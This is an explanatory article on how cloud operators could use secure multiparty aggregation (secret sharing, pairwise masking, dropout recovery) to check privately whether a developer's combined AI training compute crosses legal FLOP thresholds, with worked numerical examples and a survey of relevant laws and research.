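# Secure multiparty aggregation of compute usage across cloud and data-center operators

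## The problem of one developer using several operators

Several laws attach duties to an AI model once its training has used more than a fixed amount of computation. Operators own data centers filled with AI chips, which they use themselves or rent to developers, who train AI models on them. A developer that rents all its chips from one operator leaves a complete record there, but if it rents from five, each operator has only a partial record, and each amount can be far below the legal threshold even when the total exceeds it. Secure multiparty aggregation is a set of cryptographic methods that let several organisations add up their private numbers, and act on the result, without showing the numbers to one another. It would let a regulator find out whether the total exceeds the threshold while each operator keeps its own figure private.

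The laws measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The legal thresholds are totals, usually 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP for training one model, whereas FLOP/s is a measure of speed. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so developers use tens of thousands of chips at once, and few companies can supply that many.

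### Why no one sees the total

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) point out that every operator holds billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware. They judge that an operator can probably use these records to tell a large training run from other kinds of work and estimate how much computation the run used (known as compute accounting), without reading the customer's code or data. But no operator holds these records for its competitors' customers.

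Most reasons for renting from several operators are ordinary. Chips are scarce, prices differ, and some large operators have invested in the developers they serve. Heim and colleagues mention Anthropic, which has ties to both Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud. OpenAI, which they pair with Microsoft, has since also signed with Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon. A developer can also do a model's main training run with one operator and later rounds of fine-tuning with another. A developer might also split its work to keep its usage at each operator below a reporting threshold, much as a bank customer might make several small deposits to stay under the sum at which the bank must file a report. This is called compute structuring. An operator that supplies a third of the work may not be able to tell whether the developer split it for ordinary reasons or to avoid reporting.

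The developer knows its total compute usage, so the simplest approach is for a regulator to ask, and existing law mostly does that. Heim and colleagues object that self-reporting may be unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure the results. Operators' records would give the regulator a second source that the developer does not write.

Operators have their own reasons to keep those records private. A large customer's usage shows how much of an operator's capacity is already committed and roughly what the customer pays, and a rival could use both when bidding for the next contract. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models, so their customers are often their competitors, and a sudden jump in the chips a customer rents reveals that it has begun a big training run. Under competition law, rivals that exchange commercial figures can also look like a cartel.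 Heim and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had already opened inquiries into the ties between developers and large operators. They expect oversight to have little effect on competition, because it would apply only to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

Disclosure to the US government raises a different worry, that foreign customers will go elsewhere if they think an American operator shares their records with it. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for US companies to sell abroad, including to foreign public bodies. This seems a weaker objection than the one about rivals, at least within the US. Regulators in other industries already receive trade secrets in confidence, and the same arrangement might work here.

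### What the law counts and who must report

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the laws in force. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so carries systemic risk, once its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The model's provider, called the developer here, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model nevertheless should not be classified as carrying systemic risk. The Act does not require the operators that supplied the chips to report anything about the total.

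California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model, so a developer must add up work done months apart with different operators. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26. Both states place duties on developers concerning safety frameworks and the reporting of serious incidents, and reserve the heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company initially calculates for itself the FLOP total that determines whether it is covered.

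US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Heim and colleagues, operators were to run an identification program for foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. The operators' duties did not cover American customers, so Heim and colleagues wanted operators to record and validate domestic customers at frontier scale too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

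Since then, US rules for operators have come mainly through export control. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security held in 2009, and again in 2014, that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity over a network. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, limits such rentals. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires data centers to investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly.

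This rule sets its own threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the operations, summed over chips. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The threshold measures capacity, not work done, although that many chips running for a year at 40% of their peak would perform a little under 10^25 FLOP. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the count covers a single data center or "linked" ones, meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. On that wording, two unconnected data centers could each supply 11 million units to the same Chinese company and stay under the limit, though the company would have 22 million in total. The firm names how capacity is added up as a key issue for public comment.

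Congress has two bills on the same subject. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the *Remote Access Security Act* page on the bill tracker The Lobby. The bill would add remote access by foreign persons to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, giving the Commerce Department explicit power to regulate it. It contains no FLOP threshold and no duty to report usage. The Senate referred it to its Banking Committee, and *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, on the bill tracker PolicySoup, lists it at the committee stage. The second bill, the Cloud Security Act from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to the IANS news agency's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

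Microsoft, a large operator, wants firmer duties than that. On 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, called on the US government to make cloud companies screen customers that develop AI on their infrastructure and report questionable behaviour (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026). The customer checks are part of a five-point plan for federal legislation (Giella, *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, 2026). Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), the policy paper behind the call, proposes that providers identify who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute", who ultimately controls that access, and whether later activity points to evasion. Microsoft would have to meet these duties itself, which makes its proposal somewhat more credible, though a legal mandate would also bind its competitors.

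Customer checks of this kind would identify each operator's customers but would not by themselves show anyone what those customers rent elsewhere. So the laws with a FLOP threshold rely on the developer's own calculation of its compute use, while the measures that apply to operators include no FLOP total.

The laws' thresholds also apply to the training of one model, while a developer's rented total covers everything it did with the chips, including training several models, running failed experiments, and serving finished models to users. If the total across all operators stays under 10^26 FLOP, and the developer has no chips of its own, then none of its models can have passed 10^26 in that period. If the total goes over, one model may have passed the threshold or none may have, so the result is a reason to ask the developer questions but not proof of a breach. Operators could bring the total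 closer to what the laws count by including only workloads that look like training.

### The trusted party

If every operator and the regulator completely trusted one person, each operator could privately give that person its figure for the developer. The person would add the figures, tell the regulator only whether the sum exceeds the threshold, and forget everything else. Secure multiparty computation (MPC) protocols produce the same result without such a person. The participants exchange messages that look random, and the regulator gets its answer without anyone seeing anyone else's input. The field goes back to a puzzle that the computer scientist Andrew Yao posed in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their wealth.

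Suppose five operators, A to E, have supplied one developer with the amounts of compute below, measured in units of 10^23 FLOP. The threshold of 10^26 FLOP is then 1,000 units. For simplicity, assume the developer used all of this compute to train a single model.

| Operator | Units supplied | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 310 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| B | 270 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| C | 240 | 2.4 × 10^25 |
| D | 150 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
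| E | 90 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| **Total** | **1,060** | **1.06 × 10^26** |

The developer exceeds the threshold by 6%, yet its largest supplier sees less than a third of the threshold amount. The correct result requires data from every operator. Without even E, the smallest, the sum is 970 and the developer appears to be below the threshold. The EU's threshold is only 100 units, and A, B, C and D have each supplied more than that, so any one of them could show that the developer had exceeded it. Aggregation across operators is useful when the threshold is high compared with what a single operator supplies.

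Write x_A for operator A's figure, and so on. The trusted party computes a single bit:

b = 1 if x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D + x_E > 1,000, and b = 0 otherwise.

Each operator inputs its own x and learns nothing. The regulator inputs the developer's name and the threshold, and learns b. The developer inputs nothing, and the law decides whether it learns b. These are all design choices, and a different law could, for instance, let the regulator see the exact total of 1,060, which is easier to compute securely but reveals more.

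Cryptographers judge a real protocol by comparing it with this imaginary arrangement, which they call the "ideal" world. Suppose that B and D pool everything they saw while the protocol ran. The protocol keeps the others' figures private if a computer program that knew only B's and D's own figures, 270 and 150, and the result they were entitled to could produce messages that no feasible test could tell apart from the real ones. B and D could have made up such messages themselves, so they learn nothing about A, C or E from the real ones beyond what the result reveals. The full definition also requires that any damage a cheating group can do by interfering with the real protocol be possible in the ideal world too.

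How hard this is to achieve depends on how the participants behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. A malicious party may break the protocol in any way, for example by sending malformed messages or dropping out halfway.

MPC hides the inputs only as well as the trusted party would, so it does not hide anything that a reader could infer from the answer itself. Neither MPC nor the trusted party can verify that a figure is true. If operator C enters 140 instead of 240, the sum comes to 960 and the regulator receives the answer "not over", even though the cryptography worked correctly.

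### One named developer, or every customer

A regulator could ask the operators two different questions. The first is whether a particular developer has used more than 1,000 units in total. The regulator sends the developer's name to every operator, and each enters the developer's usage from its accounts into the computation, or zero if it has never dealt with the developer. The computation is small. The main side effect is that every operator learns whom the regulator is asking about, including operators that had no connection with the developer. That information could move a share price, so a careful design might also hide the name.

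The other question, which does not name a customer, is which customers, if any, have used more than 1,000 units across all operators. For this kind of screening, each operator enters a list of customers with a usage figure for each. The protocol has to find the entries that belong to the same customer, add them, compare each sum with the threshold, and give the regulator only the names of customers above it. Matching the entries is the hard part, because a developer may hold one account under its own name, another through a subsidiary and a third through a reseller. The protocol cannot match these accounts unless the operators have already worked out who is behind each one. The ownership checks in the November 2026 export rule, and those that Microsoft proposes, would produce some of the information needed for screening.

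Leaving out small customers would shorten the lists. Heim and colleagues argue for concentrating on the few customers at the frontier, which would spare most companies from any scrutiny. But if each operator applied a floor to its own list, a developer could again avoid detection by splitting its work among operators. With a floor of 100 units, E would leave the developer off its list, the protocol would find 970 units, and a model over the threshold would go unnoticed. Because a developer that knew the floor could plan around it, the floor would have to be low enough that a developer staying under it at every operator could not reach the threshold.

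The two tasks also differ in the legal authority they require. A named query resembles an ordinary investigation, in which an authority has some reason for its interest in a company. Screening is closer to the monitoring of bank transfers, since it processes records of customers whom nobody suspects, even if the regulator never sees them. Queries would probably be enough to check the reports of well-known developers, but only screening would find a developer that no regulator has heard of.

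### Where the proposal comes from

AI policy research has a well-developed account of operators as a source of oversight, but not of how to join their records under encryption. Heim and colleagues set out four roles for operators: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting off access. They compare these roles with the duties of airlines, which check passengers' identities, and of banks, which keep records to prevent money laundering. For the case of one customer with several suppliers, they suggest in a single sentence that operators might share information in a way that preserves privacy, but they give no protocol. Elsewhere they list formulating "privacy-preserving verification protocols" among the technical problems still to solve.

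Microsoft's paper touches on the same need from the perspective of government policy. It recommends a common international baseline for customer checks that includes record-keeping, verification of beneficial owners, and "protected information sharing", but it does not specify how the information would be shared.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published protocol or pilot for adding up AI compute across operators in this way. The general cryptography is decades old, and organisations have used it on other kinds of confidential data. A working system for compute would have to combine it with usage records that operators created for billing.

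## What operators would report and how it is measured

In the five-operator example, each operator enters a single number for the developer. To get it, the operator has to turn what it knows about the chips it rented out (how many, of what kind, for how long) into FLOP. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives developers a formula for this, and operators can use the same one:

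C = N × H × U × L

C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, U the utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach), and L the time in seconds. If the number of chips changes during that time, the operator applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

Suppose operator A supplied 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 45 days, or 3,888,000 seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s (989 TFLOP/s) with the 16-bit numbers that are standard in training. At 40% utilisation, the sum is

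20,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,888,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is A's 310 units. The chip count and the time are in A's billing records, and the peak speed is on the manufacturer's datasheet. Utilisation is harder to know. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data to arrive from memory or for other calculations to finish. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Over that range, A's figure would run from about 150 to 460 units.

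### Billing records and hardware measurements

An operator can estimate a customer's compute usage from its billing records alone, by multiplying the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed average utilisation. Heim and colleagues call the result the theoretical compute budget. It would be very hard for a customer to falsify the billing data, since the operator allocates the machines and sends the bill.

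The alternative is to measure the hardware's activity. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have executed, and an operator can also monitor memory traffic, data passing between servers, and electricity use. Electricity use is a rougher guide than the counters because, although a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one, its consumption does not rise in proportion to the work done. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial operators and concluded that operators often already collect measurements like these to improve their services. The amount of data could be hard to manage at the largest sites. On a cluster of 100,000 chips, a piece of hardware fails about every half hour, so Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead of a log from every chip.

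Invoices and instruction counters give at most an upper bound on the compute that went into one training run at that operator, because neither shows which operations contributed to which model. Hardware counts also include work that the law leaves out. For example, developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, and the European Commission says they need not count the recalculation.

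The billing estimate is an upper bound only if the operator assumes 100% utilisation, which would raise operator A's figure to about 770 units. If A assumes 40% utilisation and the developer reaches 50%, A reports too little.

### How far off the figures can be

A developer can check an operator's estimate without information about the hardware. Training most language models takes roughly 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the model and four in the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Operators normally can't do this calculation because they don't have access to the model or the data.

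The two methods agree only roughly. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both, and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found differences of up to a factor of 2. So operators could arrive at 1,060 units for a model while an honest developer calculated 530. Erben and colleagues point out that such differences make it harder to attribute a mismatch to fraud.

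Much smaller errors are enough to change the answer in the example. Suppose all five operators assumed 40% utilisation when they arrived at their joint total of 1,060. If the developer's real utilisation was different, so was the real total:

| Real utilisation | Real total (units) | Over 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 530 | No |
| 30% | 795 | No |
| 40% | 1,060 | Yes |
| 50% | 1,325 | Yes |
| 60% | 1,590 | Yes |

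The threshold result changes at a utilisation of about 37.7%. Operators' independent errors will partly cancel when the protocol adds their figures, but an error in a shared assumption pushes every figure in the same direction. Measuring utilisation would therefore be worth the extra effort for any developer near the threshold.

The Commission allows developers a margin of 30% either side of their estimate. If the same margin applies to the operators' total, a reported 1,060 could mean a true total anywhere from 742 to 1,378. Only a reported total below about 770 or above about 1,430 would show whether the true total is below or above 1,000. A regulator that would rather ask some unnecessary questions than miss a model could have the protocol compare the total with 770 instead of 1,000.

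### What operators must agree on before adding

Operators also have to count the same things in the same way, or the sum will mean little however carefully each of them measures.

Halving the number of bits in the number format typically doubles a chip's peak speed, so an H100 can perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the format. If A's customer trained with 8-bit numbers at 40% of the 8-bit peak, but A put the 16-bit peak into the formula, A would report 310 units instead of about 620. For chips that run several jobs in different formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the total. Operators cannot simply reuse the "total processing performance" they calculate for the US export rule, because it stays the same when the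 bits halve and the speed doubles.

Separating training from inference (running a finished model) is harder. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on data from an MIT research cluster could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly run the test workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also think that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting a customer to a regulator.

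Even a perfect classifier would not reproduce the legal count in the EU. The Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is public. Generating such data is inference and would look like it in an operator's records. Exploratory research and training auxiliary models look like training but need not be counted. An operator that reported only what looked like training could therefore report too little, and the total would no longer be an upper bound. It seems safer to add up everything the customer ran on AI chips and let the developer explain a high total.

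Operators must also report figures for the same period. Large training runs usually last two to four months, and fine-tuning can follow much later. If operators reported by calendar quarter, a developer that used 600 units in one quarter and 460 in the next would stay under a 1,000-unit threshold in both. A rolling window of a year or more would catch this case, though a longer window also combines more unrelated work.

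Customers can rent chips on demand, billed by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months and pay even when the chips sit idle. Suppose A's customer reserved its 20,000 chips for 60 days but used them for only 45. A would calculate about 410 units from the reservation and 310 from actual use, a difference larger than operator E's total supply. Operators could count either reserved time or time in use, but they would all have to make the same choice.

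Operators sometimes rent capacity from one another and resell it, so the same work can be counted twice. Suppose 150 of the 240 units C sold to the developer ran on chips in D's data center, and these are the same 150 units in D's records. If both operators enter their full figures, the protocol's total is 1,060, although the developer used 910. The operators need a rule that only one company in the resale chain reports the usage. D can measure the chips but may not know who is using them, while C knows its customer but may have only the bill. Having C report with measurements from D would combine what they know, but D would learn more about C's business.

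These rules deal with honest mistakes and differences in method. An operator that underreports on purpose is a separate problem.

### Detecting a run split across operators

Heim and colleagues doubt that compute structuring would be easy at the frontier. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times the compute of the last, so if the law sets its threshold just above today's models, the developer of a next-generation model would need more than ten operators to keep each part below the threshold. Few operators have that much capacity. If the threshold is 1,000 units, the argument is a good one for a model of 10,000 units, but two operators could split a model of 1,060 units and each stay well under the threshold.

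Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a method for finding split runs. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten operators are able to host frontier training.
2. Operators can record the compute, speed and network traffic of each workload without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Operators know who their customers are.
4. Operators report large workloads, and who owns them, to one another or to a central body.
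5. A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, because a model that took three years or more would be out of date.

Operators already collect most of the data that the second assumption requires. The fourth assumption is much further from current practice. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, because several countries would have to agree on a procedure.

The operator first classifies each workload. If a customer declares that a workload is training, the operator accepts that. Otherwise, it compares the workload's total FLOP, its rate in FLOP/s and the speed of the connections between its servers with a fixed limit for each. A workload that reaches all three limits counts as "training", one that reaches one or two as "potentially training", and one that reaches none as "non-training". For total FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10^24, a hundredth of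 the 10^26 threshold, so that the pieces of a split training run are still detected. They argue that disguising a workload would not help, because a developer can add fake activity but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

Such a low limit would cause false alarms. A's cluster would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 35 hours whatever it was doing, so the method would flag almost any company that serves a popular model. Seferis and Fist accept this, arguing that few companies operate at this scale and that a missed training run could be worse than an unnecessary inspection.

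Next, the method adds up one customer's suspicious workloads over every possible stretch of time. It includes workloads that ran one after another, since each could have continued training the same model. It includes workloads that ran at the same time only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, because parallel copies of a model normally have to keep sending each other updates. If any total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined rate reaches a separate limit, the regulator should inspect the customer.

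The limit on rates is useful because a high rate is visible on the first day, while a total takes weeks to build up. Seferis and Fist would set the limit so that a developer staying below it would need at least three to four years to train a frontier model. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, the limit is about 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or some 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. A's cluster runs at 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so A could flag the developer on its own. A slower run split between operators could escape this check. If three operators each did a third of the work at the same time over 18 months, each would see a rate of about 0.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, below the limit, and only their combined figures would reveal the run.

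Seferis and Fist argue for the method from their assumptions and did not test it on usage data. They note that public records of cloud workloads are not representative of frontier training. They say the method would fail in one case, when training runs in parallel with almost no exchange of data. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 cut communication between sites by a factor of about 500, but only for models of up to a billion parameters, on four servers with eight chips each. Seferis and Fist expect that at frontier scale, even a 1,000-fold cut would leave enough traffic to detect. They are less sure this holds for models whose parts are trained independently and combined at the end.

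A plain total across operators would handle that last case better than their method, because it would include all workloads, whether or not data passed between them. It would also fit EU practice, since the Commission counts the compute used to produce all the sets of weights that a developer merges into a model. However, the total would also include unrelated work.

Whichever sum the regulator prefers, someone has to combine figures from several operators, and Seferis and Fist say little about how to do this privately. They suggest replacing customers' legal names with identifiers, but rival operators or the central body could still see the usage figures. Because there are so few customers at this scale, a rival that saw 310 units next to an identifier could probably guess the customer. The test for parallel workloads would expose even more, because someone would have to compare the operators'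 traffic records to see which workloads had exchanged data.

One way around this would be to have the chips do the reporting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that signs statements about the chip's work. Software could combine the statements from many chips into a claim such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" without giving the exact number. The design is still a proposal with several unsolved technical problems. It would not cover chips that operators have already installed, so the figures for those have to come from the operators' own records.

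## Adding up figures with random masks and secret shares

Once each of the five operators has worked out its figure, the figures have to be added without the operators showing them to one another. The simplest protocol for this needs only random numbers and private channels between the operators, such as ordinary encrypted connections.

### Splitting a figure into random shares

The operators first agree on a whole number q larger than any total they could reach. They then do all their arithmetic modulo q, keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. With q = 10,000, for example, 7,204 + 3,106 comes to 310.

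Operator A wants to enter its 310 units. It picks four random numbers between 0 and 9,999 and sends one to each of the other operators. It then works out which fifth number makes all five add up to 310 modulo q, and keeps that one. The five numbers are shares of A's figure, and the method is called additive secret sharing. The other operators do the same with their own figures. Each row below shows how one operator split its figure, and each column shows what one operator ends up holding:

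| Figure | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Held by D | Held by E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 310 | 8,530 | 7,204 | 1,893 | 9,415 | 3,268 |
| B: 270 | 4,517 | 8,571 | 6,082 | 2,749 | 8,351 |
| C: 240 | 9,036 | 5,671 | 413 | 718 | 4,402 |
| D: 150 | 2,385 | 3,940 | 7,556 | 4,642 | 1,627 |
| E: 90 | 6,843 | 1,259 | 8,974 | 3,306 | 9,708 |
| **Sum modulo q** | **1,311** | **6,645** | **4,918** | **830** | **7,356** |

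Each operator adds up its column and publishes the sum. The five sums come to 21,060, which is 1,060 modulo q. This is the total of the operators' figures, because each row adds up to one operator's figure modulo q, and adding the table by columns gives the same total as adding it by rows. If the operators send their sums privately to the regulator instead of publishing them, only the regulator learns the total.

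A drew B's share, 7,204, at random without using its own figure, so B was just as likely to receive that number if A had supplied 900 units or none. Even all four shares that A sent out would reveal nothing about its figure without the share it kept. The four add up to 1,780, and every possible figure fits them equally well: A's own share would be 8,530 if its figure is 310, and 8,220 if its figure is 0. No amount of computing power can recover the figure from the four shares, because they don't contain the information needed. The published sums do reveal the total, and a group of operators can subtract its own figures from it, as it could if a trusted party had announced the total.

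In practice q should be much larger than 10,000. With q = 10,000, a total of 10,300 units would come out as 300, so a huge training run would look like a small one. A large q also helps catch mistakes. If an operator adds up the wrong shares, the result is a random number below q. That number could pass for a real total when q is 10,000, but it will almost certainly be implausibly large if q is a 64-bit number.

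### Masks that cancel

The operators in this protocol exchange 20 private messages for every sum. Pairwise masking replaces these with keys that each pair of operators sets up once. The pair can use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, in which each operator publishes a number derived from its own private key. Each then combines its private key with the other's published number, and both get the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly calculate. Both use this secret to generate the same random-looking number, called a mask. One operator adds the mask to its figure and the other subtracts it.

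Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, used this idea to add up data from mobile phones. If the operators are numbered 1 to 5, x_u is operator u's figure, and s_{u,v} is the mask that u shares with v, then u sends the regulator

y_u = x_u + Σ_{v>u} s_{u,v} − Σ_{v<u} s_{v,u} (mod q).

Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel when the regulator adds the five messages. Suppose A's masks with B, C, D and E are 4,821, 7,390, 1,156 and 9,602. A comes first in the order, so it adds all four to its 310, gets 23,279, and sends the last four digits, 3,279. With random values for the other six masks, B to E might send 9,584, 7,255, 9,016 and 1,926. The regulator adds the five messages, gets 31,060, and keeps the last four digits, which give the total of 1,060.

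For n operators there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five operators need 10 keys and ten need 45. The keys can last for years, but the masks must be new every time. If A used the same four masks next quarter, when its figure had risen to 450, it would send 3,419, and the regulator could subtract last quarter's 3,279 to learn that A's figure had risen by 140. Reuse would reveal more if the regulator asked about a company that A had never dealt with. A's figure would then be zero, so its message would be the sum of its masks, and the regulator could subtract that sum from every other message A had sent with the same masks. To avoid this, each pair can generate its mask from the key and a label that names the developer, the period and the attempt. The label should include the attempt because operators sometimes have to correct a figure and run the sum again.

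Masks made this way are safe only while nobody can break the key agreement. A large quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman and unmask saved messages, but the operators could switch to a newer key agreement method that should resist such an attack. Plain random shares don't have this weakness if the channels that carry them are secure.

### When an operator drops out

Suppose E agrees on keys with the others but never sends its message. The regulator adds the other four messages and gets 9,134, which is not the correct total because E's masks have not cancelled. The other operators could each reveal the mask they shared with E. These masks add up to 8,164 modulo q, and subtracting that leaves 970, the correct total for A to D. But if another operator went offline before answering, the regulator would have to ask the rest for the masks they shared with that operator too. With thousands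 of phones, this could go on for many rounds.

Bonawitz and colleagues avoid these repeated rounds by having each participant hand out shares of its private key in advance, so that any large enough group of the others can rebuild it. The protocol uses the method Shamir published in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), because rebuilding a key from additive shares requires all of them.

Shamir's method hides the secret in a polynomial. A quadratic curve has three coefficients, so three points determine it and two do not. Suppose the secret is 42, and the arithmetic is modulo the prime number 97. The owner picks two random coefficients, say 15 and 8, and forms

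f(x) = 42 + 15x + 8x² (mod 97).

The five shares are f(1) = 65, f(2) = 7, f(3) = 62, f(4) = 36 and f(5) = 26. The secret is f(0), and any three shares determine it. For the first three, the formula is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) = 195 − 21 + 62 = 236, which is 42 modulo 97. Someone with only the shares 65 and 7 learns nothing about the secret, because every secret from 0 to 96 fits some value of the third share. If f(3) were 20 instead of 62, for example, the secret would be 0.

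With such shares of E's private key, any three operators can help the regulator recalculate all of E's masks, even if a fourth has gone offline. But if E was only slow, and its message of 1,926 arrives after the regulator has recalculated the masks, the regulator can remove them and read E's figure, 90. A dishonest regulator could do the same by pretending that E's message had not arrived.

The solution is for each operator to add a second mask, generated from a random seed of its own. If E's second mask is 3,500, E sends 5,426 instead of 1,926. E also gives the other operators Shamir shares of the seed. If E's message arrives in time, they give the regulator their shares of the seed so that it can remove the second mask, and the masks E shares with other operators cancel as usual. If the message doesn't arrive in time, they give the regulator their shares of E's private key instead. An honest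 operator never hands over both kinds of share. If the message arrives after the regulator has recalculated E's shared masks, the regulator can therefore work out only 3,590, which is E's figure plus a second mask it doesn't know.

The regulator might still tell some operators that E had dropped out and others that it had not. With a threshold of three, the regulator would need six shares to rebuild both secrets, and five honest operators would give it only five. If one operator secretly gave it both of its shares, the regulator could collect six, so the threshold has to be four. To guard against a dishonest server, Bonawitz and colleagues add a round in which the participants sign the list of those still taking part and check one another's signatures.

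This method produces the total only for the participants who remain. That is fine for phones, where a company wants to know what a large group has in common and a few missing members make little difference. But it gives the wrong answer for a legal threshold. In this example, the remaining operators' total is 970, which is under the threshold of 1,000, but the developer has used 1,060.

It would be better here to use Shamir's method to share the figures themselves. Shamir shares can be added just like additive ones, because the sum of two polynomials is a polynomial whose value at zero is the sum of the two secrets. If the five operators split their figures this way, E could go offline as soon as it had sent out its shares, and the sums from any three of the others would still give 1,060. However, any three operators could also combine their shares to reconstruct every figure.

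### What a secure sum costs

Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol for federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a server. Each phone's message is therefore a long list of numbers, or vector, and not a single figure. They timed a prototype, written in Java and running on one processor core, with vectors of 100,000 numbers. The server's computing time depended heavily on how many phones dropped out:

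| Phones that drop out | 500 phones | 1,000 phones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 s | 4.9 s |
| 10% | 62 s | 181 s |
| 30% | 143 s | 414 s |

For each missing phone, the server had to recalculate a 100,000-number mask for every phone that remained. Generating these masks took almost all the computing time, while a phone needed only about a third of a second to prepare encrypted shares for the 999 others. For five operators with one number each, the computation should take a small fraction of a second, even with this 2017 code.

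Most later research tries to make the sum more efficient for much larger groups, or to remove the need for phones to wait for each other. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the waiting problem. If ten phones become available each second, gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and by then the first ones may have gone offline. Pairwise masking can't avoid this, because a phone's masks can't be calculated until its partners are known. In Willow's protocol, each phone sends a single encrypted message whenever it is ready, and a small committee later helps the server decrypt only the sum. For vectors of 100,000 numbers, each phone uploads less than 500 kilobytes and adds 407 milliseconds of server computing time. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) also needs only one message per phone, and reports less than a second of server computing time even as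 the number of phones grows.

The newest designs mostly reduce the committee's work. With 1,024 participants, the server in *Lighthouse* (Garg, Kavousi and colleagues, 2026) sends the committee less than a hundredth as much data as in Willow. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) lets the committee check a sum over eight million participants in under a second, using a proof of less than 60 kilobytes. Hafezi and colleagues also found and closed a gap in Willow's security proof. Five companies that don't need the extra speed would do better with an older, simpler protocol that more people have examined.

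In *DisAgg*, Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) go back to adding shares directly. Each phone splits its vector with a variant of Shamir's method and sends the shares to a small committee of other phones, which add them up and return only the sums. In their simulations with 100,000 phones and vectors of 100,000 numbers, this was 4.6 times as fast as OPA. The drawback is how much data the committee has to receive. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that with a million phones and a million numbers each, every member would download more than 12 gigabytes. With five operators and one 128-bit number each, each member would download 80 bytes.

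Recovery from dropouts also takes less computing time than it used to. In the design described in *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026), recovery takes the central server 2.4 seconds for a small image-recognition model and is needed only in rounds where something has gone wrong.

### Sending the shares to independent servers

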